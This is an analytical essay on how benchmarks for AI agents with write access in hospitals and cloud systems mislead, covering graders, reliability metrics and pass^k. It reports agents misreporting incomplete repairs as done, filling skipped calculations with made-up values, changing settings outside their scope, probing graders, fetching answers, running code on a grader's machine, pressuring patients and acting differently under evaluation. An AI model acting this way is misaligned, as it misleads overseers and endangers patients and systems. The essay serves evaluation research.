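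The top-three rule also inflates the agents' scores a little. It makes sense for diagnosis, because several components can fail together and an engineer can check three candidates quickly. But an agent about to restart something has to pick one. If only first answers counted, Flash would be credited with locating 6 of 13 faults instead of 8, and its overall score would drop to 55.93%.

Grading can also reject correct answers. In the paper's sample localization problem, the answer must exactly match the name of the faulty service. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer benchmark, reports that this kind of label matching often causes this error.

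### Two systems with nothing wrong

The team also ran two detection problems, one for each application, in which the orchestrator injected no fault. Only GPT-4 recognized them as normal. The other three agents raised false alarms, for example by mistaking ordinary test traffic for a fault.

These two controls appear to be excluded from the 48 problems and the headline score. The paper's list of faults adds up to 50 problems with the controls and 48 without them. Flash also scored 100% on detection, which would have been impossible if the controls had counted, because it got at least one of them wrong.

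All 13 graded detection problems contain a fault, so a program that always answered "yes" would also score 100%. Flash answered "yes" to all 13 and raised a false alarm on a healthy system, so its published detection results are hard to distinguish from that program's. Even if it got every other item wrong, the program would score 22% overall (13 of 59), ahead of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 got only 9 of the 13 detection problems right, but it was the only agent to show that it could tell a healthy system from a broken one, though two controls are far too few to establish how reliably.

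False alarms matter much more in operation than in this suite. A real service is healthy most of the time, so an agent that monitors it continuously will mostly be checking a system with no fault. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time if the agent has read-only access, but an agent with write access may start repairing a service that works.

An agent can also correctly answer "yes" for the wrong reason. Microsoft's paper describes an agent that reported a real fault but cited normal traffic unrelated to the fault as its evidence, and the grader passed the answer. AIOpsLab has an optional second grader, a language model that reads the agent's reasoning, and the team suggests using it for such cases.

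### What the repair grader can and cannot catch

After a mitigation attempt, AIOpsLab checks the state of the whole system, including whether all the services are running. The team chose this over checking only the component with the planted fault because an agent may damage something else while fixing it. An agent fails if it restores the database's privileges but leaves the booking service down. Checking the whole system is an advantage over MedAgentBench.

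The check also accepts unexpected solutions. This suits the work because engineers often restore a service by rolling back a release or moving jobs to another machine, then look for the cause the next day. A check that required one particular sequence of commands would fail many good repairs.

A check that all services are up can pass a bad repair. In the revoked-credentials problem, an agent could switch off the database's access control, which would let Geo reconnect but would also let in anyone else who reached the database. It could delete the database and create a new one, losing the old data. Or it could restore the privileges but also restart a dozen healthy services and double the memory limit of a few more, leaving somebody to explain those changes later. Every service would be up after each of these repairs. A problem's designer can write stricter checks, but only for the bad repairs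 they think of in advance.

A check made soon after a repair also can't show that the repair will last. In Microsoft's example of high memory use, the restart would pass a check of whether the services are running, but the alert might return the following night.

Something similar happened on ITBench, a comparable benchmark from IBM. Chen and colleagues reviewed the records of their agent, STRATUS, and found that it had solved eight ITBench problems by restarting the failing pods one at a time. Restarting cleared the planted faults because the fault injector no longer recognized the new pods. The researchers acknowledge that this may not work in real systems, where a bad configuration persists after a restart. On AIOpsLab, they judged that every successful repair had addressed either the root cause or the condition that triggered the failure. This is decent evidence that the grader accepted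 few bad repairs for these particular faults, but it covers nine repairs and comes from the agent's own developers, led by the first author of the AIOpsLab paper.

Like MedAgentBench, AIOpsLab scores all failures the same, whether the agent leaves the system unchanged or takes down three more services. An experiment with STRATUS suggests the difference between such failures is large. Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 2 of 13 mitigation problems when it could try only one plan, 3 when it could retry from the state its last attempt had left, and 9 when software undid each failed attempt before the next. Chen and colleagues conclude that failed repairs tend to worsen the system and make it harder to fix.

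STRATUS decides when to stop by checking whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed and whether the components are healthy. These checks are sensible, and broader than the single check the AIOpsLab paper gives as an example, but they mean that the agent and the grader miss some of the same problems. A repair that discarded old data could pass both sets of checks.

### Guardrails and use in production

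Microsoft's paper calls the interface between agent and cloud "guard-rails" because it keeps the test in a controlled environment. These guard-rails are part of the benchmark, so a company that connects a high-scoring agent to its own cluster will run it without the orchestrator that validated every command, unless the company builds an equivalent.

*Building AI Agents for Autonomous Clouds* (Shetty, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, lists "adequate controls for agent operations" among the requirements for such a framework. These are controls for agents to use, not limits on what agents can do. Agents may need to change configuration files or restart machines, so the framework should give them the means to do it.

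The same paper describes agents as nearly able to handle production incidents independently, in minutes instead of hours, and proposes a framework that could run anywhere from a sandbox to a live system. The proposal is less reckless than it sounds, because engineers sometimes inject faults into live systems to test their resilience. However, the published scores all come from test deployments of demonstration applications. Shetty and colleagues also mention practitioners at an unnamed company who had to delay deploying an agent because realistic user traffic for testing was so hard to get.

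Microsoft announced AIOpsLab as a research project that follows the company's security standards and Responsible AI principles, and suggested that developers building agents on Azure use it to evaluate and improve them. In the announcement, Microsoft did not specify a score at which an agent may act on a customer's systems. This is reasonable for a research tool, and it leaves buyers to set that score themselves.

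The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) ranks evaluations by realism. AIOpsLab tests agents on a controlled but active system, which puts it on the fourth level. At the highest level, the agent makes limited changes that can be rolled back, such as in a canary, where engineers try a change on a small part of a service first.

### Scores since then

The most recent model with a published score on AIOpsLab itself appears to be Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is over a year old and several generations behind. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it on the 86-problem suite with the benchmark's reference harness, and it passed 49 problems (57.0%). Comparing this overall score with Flash's doesn't show whether there has been progress, because the two were tested on different suites.

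The mitigation results are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 10 of 13 systems, compared with 6 of 13 for GPT-4o using the same reference harness in tests by Chen and colleagues. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 2 of the 13 root-cause problems. Yang and colleagues think the model matches symptoms to their usual repairs, such as a restart or a rollback, without working out what went wrong. They may well be right, and that would be a reason for caution, because this approach fails on unusual incidents. But the root-cause task also requires the model to pick the benchmark's own label for a fault, so some of the 11 failures could be disagreements over labels.

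The harness affects scores on AIOpsLab at least as much as it did on MedAgentBench. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from 2024, scores 14.7% with the reference harness. Yang and colleagues built a harness that separates the part of the agent that investigates from the part that makes changes, and the same model scored 58.1% with it. It solved one more problem than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the reference harness.

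Their headline result is higher still, 66.3% for Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. It counts a problem as solved if any of five separate attempts succeeded, and the average over the five attempts was 38.6%. Each attempt on a benchmark starts with a newly broken copy of the system, but an agent on a live system has to continue from whatever state its first attempt left.

The suite had grown to 100 problems by the time of the 2025 talk, but adding more problems of the same kind may not keep it useful for long. Clark and colleagues, who tested models from early 2026, found that the problems they carried over from AIOpsLab and ITBench "pose limited challenges" to agents with strong models. The code has also been public since December 2024, according to Microsoft's project page, and it includes the expected answers. The logs and metrics are new in every run, as Shetty and colleagues point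 out, so a model can't have memorized those. It could still have learned from the code which faults the benchmark plants, and where.

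## What stricter and more lifelike tests find

MedAgentBench never carries out an agent's orders, and AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards. These limitations weaken the first two premises, that the grader passes only correct work and that the test resembles the live system. In 2026 several groups published tests that address some of these problems with longer tasks, messier systems and graders that examine the state in which the agent left the system. Agents score much lower on these tests. The reasons they fail are more useful than the scores for deciding whether to give an agent write access.

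### Specialists' questions in a working record

*PhysicianBench* draws its 100 tasks from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice and the specialist reads the patient's chart and replies. The tasks cover 21 specialties, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed them. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. The agent searches the record, decides what to do, places the orders and writes a plan. The record includes clinical notes, which MedAgentBench leaves out.

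In this test, the agent's orders take effect. When it prescribes a drug, the server stores the prescription, and a grading program later looks for it in the record. This check gives no credit for the agent's own account of what it did.

*PhysicianBench* divides each task into checkpoints. In an example on its website, a patient whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure, and asks whether the current dose of hydrocortisone is enough. Five checkpoints require the agent to find the relevant lab results, recognize that 15 mg a day is at the low end of the usual range, propose new morning and evening doses, refer the patient to a cardiologist, and write down what to do if the symptoms persist. A sixth covers the completeness and safety of the written plan. A program checks for the referral, and a language model grades most of the rest using a rubric.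 In the recorded run, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints.

An agent passes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed the most tasks, at 46.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.7%. Newer models would presumably do better.

The 46.3% success rate probably understates the quality of the work because grading is all-or-nothing. Tasks average 6.7 checkpoints, so an agent that passed each one 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 46% of the tasks. The error analysis also supports this. Both leading models rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, their approach was broadly right but they left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning.

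GPT-5.5 failed to place the right order in 19% of its failed checkpoints. In the most common of these failures, the agent describes the order correctly in its note but never places it. If the order was for a referral, a doctor who read the note would believe the patient had one.

### Insurance rules, long queues and raw scans

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on administrative work in health care. It simulates 20 health-care applications and sets 75 tasks in three areas: a clinic's requests for an insurer's approval of a treatment (prior authorization), the insurer's review of such requests, and nurses' outreach to patients who need long-term support. The agent works from a handbook of 1,290 documents and can't undo a step after submitting it. The best of 30 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 28.0% of the tasks.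 The benchmark does not yet have a strong human baseline, and its lead authors work at Actava AI, the company behind Cura 1T.

Two variations bring the test closer to an ordinary working day. In the first, the agent received a queue of 25 cases in a single session, and GPT-5.5's success rate on insurance reviews fell from 32.0% to 2.7%. In the sessions that the researchers inspected, agents typically had 21 cases open at once and finished few of them. A sensible harness would give the agent one case at a time, so this result is more a warning about harness design than about the model. The second variation exposed a problem that is harder to fix through design. One copy of GPT-5.5 acted for the clinic and another for the insurer on 23 requests. The clinic's agent had completed 30.4% of these alone, but the pair completed none, mostly because the insurer's agent never reached a final medical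 decision.

Some agents also reached the goal by improper means. In 337 failed attempts, after a patient refused a care program, the agent kept rewording and widening the offer until the patient agreed. χ-Bench's grader fails such attempts, but a grader that checked only for consent in the record would have passed them.

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests agents on raw data: CT and MRI scans, very large images of tissue slides, and database tables with more than 800,000 rows. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43 of the 75 tasks (57.3%), while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 38 each. Results varied a lot by type of data. The best agents marked the tumor area correctly on 9 of 10 slides, but no agent passed more than 3 of the 10 CT tasks.

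The 57.3% score is not an estimate of how often the agent would succeed in a hospital. The researchers discarded any category in which every agent passed every task, so the test leaves out the easiest work. They also grouped questions together so that guessing would rarely succeed, so one wrong answer can fail a whole task. The agent writes its answers to a file, and no task requires it to place an order, so the score is little direct evidence about write access.

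Claude Opus 5 answered 48 of 51 database questions correctly when they were split into five smaller tasks, but only 27 when they came in a single task. In the single task, it left 24 calculations undone and filled the gaps with the most frequent answers from its training examples. The file still looked complete. If an agent did this with values in a patient's chart, nobody reading the chart would have a reason to doubt them.

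In PhysicianBench and χ-Bench, tools return data in a structured form. The criticism behind HealthRex's SimEHR, that clinicians have to click through screens and work out where to look, applies to both. There is some evidence that the interface matters. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same tools as shell commands instead of structured calls, its success rate on insurance reviews dropped from 32.0% to 25.3%, though it changed little in the other two areas. A screen full of menus differs from a structured call far more than a shell command does. A hospital can reasonably test an agent through FHIR if the agent will use FHIR on the wards, but a FHIR score is weak evidence for an agent that will operate the ordinary screens.

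### Noise, deeper faults and unfinished repairs

AIOpsLab injects one fault into an otherwise quiet system. SREGym, the benchmark by Clark and colleagues, has 90 problems. Its faults can be in the hardware or the operating system as well as the application, and several can occur together. Unrelated programs may crash and recover in the background, as they do in production, and the agent has to diagnose and repair the failure in one session. SREGym also hides the software that injects the faults. In AIOpsLab, an agent could find that software and switch it off, which an engineer can't do in a real outage.

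Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the failure in 60.8% of runs on problems from the older benchmarks, but in only 28.2% of runs on the 13 problems with new kinds of failure. These figures are rough, since the same agent scored 48.7% on those 13 problems when background noise was added, and the noise is unlikely to have helped.

In one problem, a disk occasionally returns read errors. Clark and colleagues ran two agents on it three times, and every time the agent blamed the application's error handling and never suggested examining the disk. Agents also tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, which was sometimes the noise.

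*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the state in which an agent leaves a system. It has only 12 tasks, but some run on physical machines, and the agent has full administrator rights. Separate checks test whether the service works, whether the repair survives a restart, and whether the agent cleaned up. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on function, 80.9% on durability and 38.9% on cleanup.

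The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. One reproduces a real incident at a university computing center, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its registry entry. The strongest agents restored the service, but hardly any removed the marker that flagged the incident as open. This is a clerical lapse and less serious than an outage, but the marker would mislead the next engineer on duty.

Claude Fable 5 had the highest mean score, 89.2%, which includes partial credit. It completed 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly. A buyer who mistook the mean score for a success rate would expect about one in nine repairs to be imperfect, when the actual rate was two in nine.

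InfraBench also shows that an agent can do damage when it is only trying to read data. In one task, the agent must recover a database using a log of recent changes. Opening the database before copying the log can discard the entries needed for the recovery, and 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once.

### Incident-Arena's two gates

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how repairs go wrong. It has 20 tasks on three applications: an online shop and a business-management system that companies use, and an imitation of the chat service Slack that the team built. The applications receive traffic throughout. The agent has an hour, limited permissions, and read-only access to metrics and logs.

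In one task, deletions fail and background jobs stop because of faults in the database's permissions and the job queue's settings. An agent could make the errors disappear by giving the application full rights over the database and emptying the queue, but this would leave a security hole and lose the waiting jobs.

Two gates are meant to stop repairs of this kind from passing. After the agent says it has finished, the outcome gate checks for three minutes whether new requests succeed, and how quickly, against limits taken from the healthy system. In the safety gate, a program then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see if the repair holds, and checks that the agent stayed within the scope of the task and left protected data intact. An attempt succeeds only if it passes both gates. For each task, the team confirmed that a reference repair passes and that doing nothing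 fails.

Fu and colleagues ran ten models at several levels of reasoning effort, 3,000 trials in all:

| | Passed the safety gate | Failed the safety gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed the outcome gate** | 1,139 | 990 |
| **Failed the outcome gate** | 246 | 625 |

The outcome gate passed 71% of the attempts, but only 38% passed both gates. Nearly half of the repairs that restored the service therefore failed the safety gate.

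The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high level of effort, passed about 64% of its attempts. The paper gives this figure as 64.3%, 65% and 60.0% in different places. It has other inconsistencies too, so the pattern in its results is more trustworthy than the exact counts. For example, one table shows Claude Opus 5.5 never solving a certain task, but a chart shows it succeeding in all three attempts.

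The lead author's company, Abundant AI, is a business, and a test that leading models still fail is better publicity than one they have mastered. The safety gate may also be too strict in places. Its checks are hidden and the instructions are deliberately short, so some agents may have crossed limits they were never told about. In one task, all 150 attempts restored the service, but 135 failed the safety gate. The task may contain a subtle trap that agents ought to notice, or the check may be unreasonable.

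The team sorted the failures by cause. One attempt can appear in several rows:

| What went wrong | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting outside the permitted scope | 448 |
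| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

Agents often found the repair easily but still failed. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 attempts, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but 672 of these attempts (41%) failed.

About half of those 672 failed only the outcome gate. In some, the agent stopped while a backlog of requests was still draining or a restart was under way. More often, the fault had left duplicate or inconsistent records, and the service could not recover until somebody cleared them. Most of the others failed a safety check because the agent kept making changes. In 145 attempts, it moved a database's maintenance window to another unsafe time. In 38, it fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

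Fu and colleagues conclude that agents' main difficulty is knowing when to stop. Among attempts in which the agent applied the full fix, 69.6% passed if it changed nothing afterwards and 53.0% passed if it did. The later changes may not have caused the lower pass rate, since an agent that sees the service still having problems has a good reason to keep working. But the team also compared attempts at the same task, and on 11 of 12 tasks, agents that finished quickly did better than those that took longer.

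Across eight models with the same five reasoning-effort settings, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, which cost 2.3 times as much.

Agents' reports of success are also unreliable. In tasks with more than one fault, the agent made only part of the repair in 595 attempts and declared 549 of those complete. In a separate experiment, a hidden program put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 attempts, each time because a single test had worked in the moment before the fault returned. Engineers make this mistake too, but a company that lets an agent close its own incidents would still need an independent check on the system a few minutes later.

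### From the right diagnosis to the wrong repair

Several cloud tests grade only the diagnosis, and their scores are often higher. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a running system and recorded what each diagnostic tool returned. They replay these recordings to agents, so every agent investigates exactly the same incident, which a live test can't guarantee. However, the agents can't change anything in the system. The best models named the right component and type of fault in 78% of cases on one application and 68% on the other.

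Agents often reached the right diagnosis on incomplete evidence. Each of the 754 cases comes with a map of the observations that would justify the diagnosis, and in about three cases out of ten, GPT-5 gave the right answer without making all of them. Experienced engineers also skip steps when the pattern is familiar, and a person who reviews the diagnosis can fill in the missing checks. If an agent acts on its diagnosis immediately, nobody can make those checks first.

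Agents can also diagnose a failure correctly and then fail to repair it. In SREGym, agents that made a correct diagnosis repaired the failure in 68% to 89% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise. The gap was wider in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi and colleagues, 2026), where 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action, according to Fu and colleagues' summary of the study. SREGym's agents can see whether a repair worked and try again, which may explain part of the difference.

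Conversely, SREGym's agents repaired 22% to 62% of the failures they had diagnosed wrongly, sometimes because a standard remedy such as a restart happened to work and sometimes because they detected that the problem persisted and reconsidered. A success rate counts both the same way, although reconsidering is good engineering and relying on a lucky restart will fail sooner or later.

### Graders that err in both directions

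A grader that checked only whether the service was restored would have passed the 990 attempts that failed the safety gate. Stricter grading can also produce errors. For example, PhysicianBench can fail an agent for leaving one rubric item out of its note, even if the agent made the right decision.

A grader can even reward recklessness. Chen and colleagues removed parts of χ-Bench's handbook. With only the operations half or only the medical half, GPT-5.5 became so cautious about prior authorizations that it sometimes refused to submit them. With neither half, it simply submitted them and its success rate was modestly higher, although a real insurer would surely prefer a clinic that had read the rules.

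Language models now do much of the grading, because no simple program can judge a treatment plan. Chen and colleagues asked a health-care worker to check the model that grades χ-Bench. The worker agreed with it on 66 of 69 decisions, though these covered only nine attempts by one agent. The original grader was a Claude model. When a different model regraded the results, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 28.0% to 21.8% while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%, which cut Claude's lead from 7.1 percentage points to 0.9.

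Fu and colleagues got a similar result when they asked four models to look for signs of cheating in the same 2,272 attempts. Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% of them and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. The models agreed more closely on which attempts were more suspicious than others. Such graders may therefore be good enough to rank agents, but their absolute scores are much less reliable.

### Rankings that do not carry over

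Even the ranking of models may hold for only one test. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points on PhysicianBench but lost to it by 7 on χ-Bench. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra on HealthAgentBench, 57.3% to 50.7%, but trailed it on Incident-Arena, 54% to 59% with all effort levels combined. The tests differ in their harnesses and graders as well as their tasks, and some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a hospital that chose an agent from any one of these tables would be taking a risk.

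### Models that recognize a test

A test that closely resembles the live system can still fail the second premise if the model can tell the two apart. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and newer models are probably better at it. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its score may not carry over to real use. The direction of the error is hard to predict, because the model might take more care than it would on a ward, or less because the patient is not real. Some agents also look for the grader. Of the 27 commands that Gao and colleagues flagged as risky in InfraBench's logs, 22 probed the grading system, and one agent twice fetched the published solution. In an early version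 of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the grader's machine. Fu and colleagues have since removed formatting and phrasing from their instructions that might reveal the test. This is worth doing, but a simulation can never establish how the model behaves when it believes the patients are real.

### Whether hard tests understate agents

Defenders of these agents can fairly reply that the new tests are hard on purpose. Incident-Arena's tasks were designed to target known weaknesses of the leading models. Gao and colleagues plan to add tasks to InfraBench that strong agents will complete about half the time. A score near 50% on such a test partly reflects the designers' choice of difficulty. Most work in a hospital or a data center is more routine than a specialist consultation or two simultaneous faults, and an agent that fails half of PhysicianBench might renew simple prescriptions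 almost flawlessly. People would fail some of these tasks too, although few of the tests include a human score. DBA-Bench, which covers database repair, is an exception.

This reply is right about the level of the scores. GPT-5.5's 89.4% on MedAgentBench and 46.3% on PhysicianBench are both poor estimates of how often it would succeed on a particular clinic's orders. A sample of those orders, scored by a grader as strict as the new ones, would give a better estimate.

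The reply is less convincing when applied to how the agents failed. Tasks are not labeled as routine, so an agent with write access has to notice when a refill that looks simple is not. Many of the failures also had little to do with difficulty. The agents in Incident-Arena usually found the right action within minutes, but then stopped before the queue had drained or kept adjusting settings that were already correct. An agent that does this could also spoil an easy repair.

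## Repeated use: consistency and the number of trials needed

A hospital that lets an agent renew prescriptions will give it much the same task hundreds of times a week. The third premise of the argument for deployment is that the success rate from a benchmark will hold over all these uses. MedAgentBench gives each model one attempt per task, so its scores can't show whether an agent that passed a task would pass it again. A success rate based on a few dozen tasks can also be far from the true rate.

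### One success or every success

Researchers who run each task several times can average pass@1 over all the attempts. They can also report pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the share on which all k succeed. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analysis, attributes pass@k to research on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Pass@k suits code generation because a programmer can test five candidate programs and keep one that works. Doses given to a patient can't be tested and discarded in this way, so pass^k is the relevant figure for agents with write access.

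To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. *WRIT* (2026) gives the formula as the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent passes a task in four of five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the task contributes 0.6 to the average for pass^2.

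Suppose two agents both score 90% on a single attempt. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of passing each task, while the steady agent always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. Over eight attempts at each task, the erratic agent's pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the steady agent's is still 90%.

Consistency does not reduce the number of errors. Each agent makes about 100 errors over 1,000 varied orders and has about a 43% chance of completing eight randomly chosen orders without a mistake. The agents differ in how their errors are distributed across the orders.

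The steady agent is easier to deploy safely, because a hospital can give people the tasks it fails, while the erratic agent could get any order wrong. But if nobody works out which tasks the steady agent fails, it is arguably worse, because it makes the same mistake for every patient of the same kind, and running it again produces the same wrong order. A hospital could expose the erratic agent's mistakes by having it draft each order twice and holding any order on which the drafts disagree. If the errors were independent, both drafts would be wrong only 1% of the time, though staff would have to review about 18% of orders. This works only for drafts, before anything reaches the record.

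### Twenty attempts at each task

Real agents fall between these extremes, and two with nearly the same pass@1 can differ widely in consistency. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as issuing refunds, changing bookings and granting employees access to software. After each run, a program checked the final state of the databases for missing, wrong or extra changes.

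| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Share of successes from tasks it always passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

The last column is pass^20 divided by pass@1. GPT-6 Astra is mostly consistent, while most of Kimi K3's successes came on tasks that it failed on other attempts. A buyer who saw only their single-attempt scores, which are one point apart, would treat them as equals. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, which would look impressive if reported alone.

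Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer, a language model whose replies can differ from run to run after a fixed opening request. Real customers vary too, so the figures are still useful, but they probably overstate how much an agent would vary on identical input.

In about 80% of the failed attempts, averaged across models, the main problem was that the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. MedAgentBench can't detect many of these problems because it reports success for every order.

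Coding agents' scores in *SWE Atlas* (2026) also fall by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3, so it got each task right either every time or never. On another group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the same failures kept recurring, so more attempts would not have helped them.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

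*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of the problem so far. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, each tested on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require browsing the web and working with files. The researchers also used 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench and excluded 24 others because of errors in the benchmark.

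The agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. It then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with tool faults injected at a 20% probability. After each task, it rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

| Metric | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether attempts at a task all pass or all fail | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate |
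| Trajectory consistency (types) | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between runs |
| Trajectory consistency (order) | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 1 − average normalized edit distance between runs |
| Resource consistency | Whether cost and time stay stable | exp(−average of σ/μ), the standard deviation over the mean |
| Robustness to faults, format changes or rewording | How much accuracy survives the disturbance | min(disturbed accuracy / normal accuracy, 1) |
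| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 1 − average gap between the two, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence |
| Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure |

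Overall reliability is R = (R_con + R_rob + R_pred) / 3. R_con averages outcome, trajectory and resource consistency. R_rob averages the three robustness ratios, and R_pred is the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately.

A task that the agent passes in all five runs scores 1 on outcome consistency, while four passes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. A task that it always fails also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists one agent with 12.9% accuracy and another with 79.2%, both with an outcome consistency of 0.84. Luck also affects the score when there are only five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would average 0.2 rather than 0.

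### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over 24 months, accuracy improved greatly but reliability improved only slightly. Three of Princeton's results pages show this pattern from an early model to a recent one: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
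|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability (Brier) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The headline result depends partly on the scale. Reliability starts at 0.70, so it has little room to rise. The shortfall in reliability fell by 63% from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, which is not very different from the 74% fall in the error rate.

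But more than four-fifths of that gain in reliability came from the predictability score, which depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always reports full confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it becomes more "predictable" just by passing more tasks. Outcome consistency matters more for repeated use, and it rose only from 0.76 to 0.83 while accuracy nearly quadrupled. GPT-5.5's consistency score implies that it passed some runs and failed others on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks.

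Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents also tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. This may be harmless when an agent is looking up lab results, but during a database repair the order can determine whether data are lost.

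Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, but rewording caused more trouble. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its accuracy when the instructions were paraphrased. This matters in clinical use because doctors do not all phrase a request the same way.

Discrimination matters for deployment because even an erratic agent would be manageable if it could identify its likely failures and pass them to a person. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied the same framework to CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Agents' confidence varied with the number of tool errors they encountered, which had no correlation with success. A hospital shouldn't yet use an agent's confidence to decide which orders a doctor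 sees.

An error in the study's preprint formula gave any task without a unanimous result a consistency of zero, which produced the low range of 30% to 75% that the team first publicized. The corrected averages across both benchmarks range from 55% to 87%. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from an accessible file or public websites, and they blocked both routes for the final version.

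One reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected to weighting the dimensions equally without guidance for particular uses, and to relying on models' reports of their own confidence. The reviewer also noted that neither benchmark covers a field like health care. That criticism is fair, because 26 airline tasks are weak evidence about how agents would handle drug orders. The finding that agents often fail tasks they have passed is better supported, since Li and colleagues also found it with newer models and many more tasks.

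In *New Paper*, their post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list ways they could be wrong. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They doubt this, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They also accept that inconsistency would stop mattering if accuracy were high enough, and they put that level at 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work.

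### Thirty thousand clean trials

Testing for accuracy that high takes many trials. If an agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate when all n trials succeed. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

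An agent that passed all 300 MedAgentBench tasks would therefore have shown only that it fails less than about 1% of the time, assuming the tasks are independent. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, the 30,000 rises to about 47,000.

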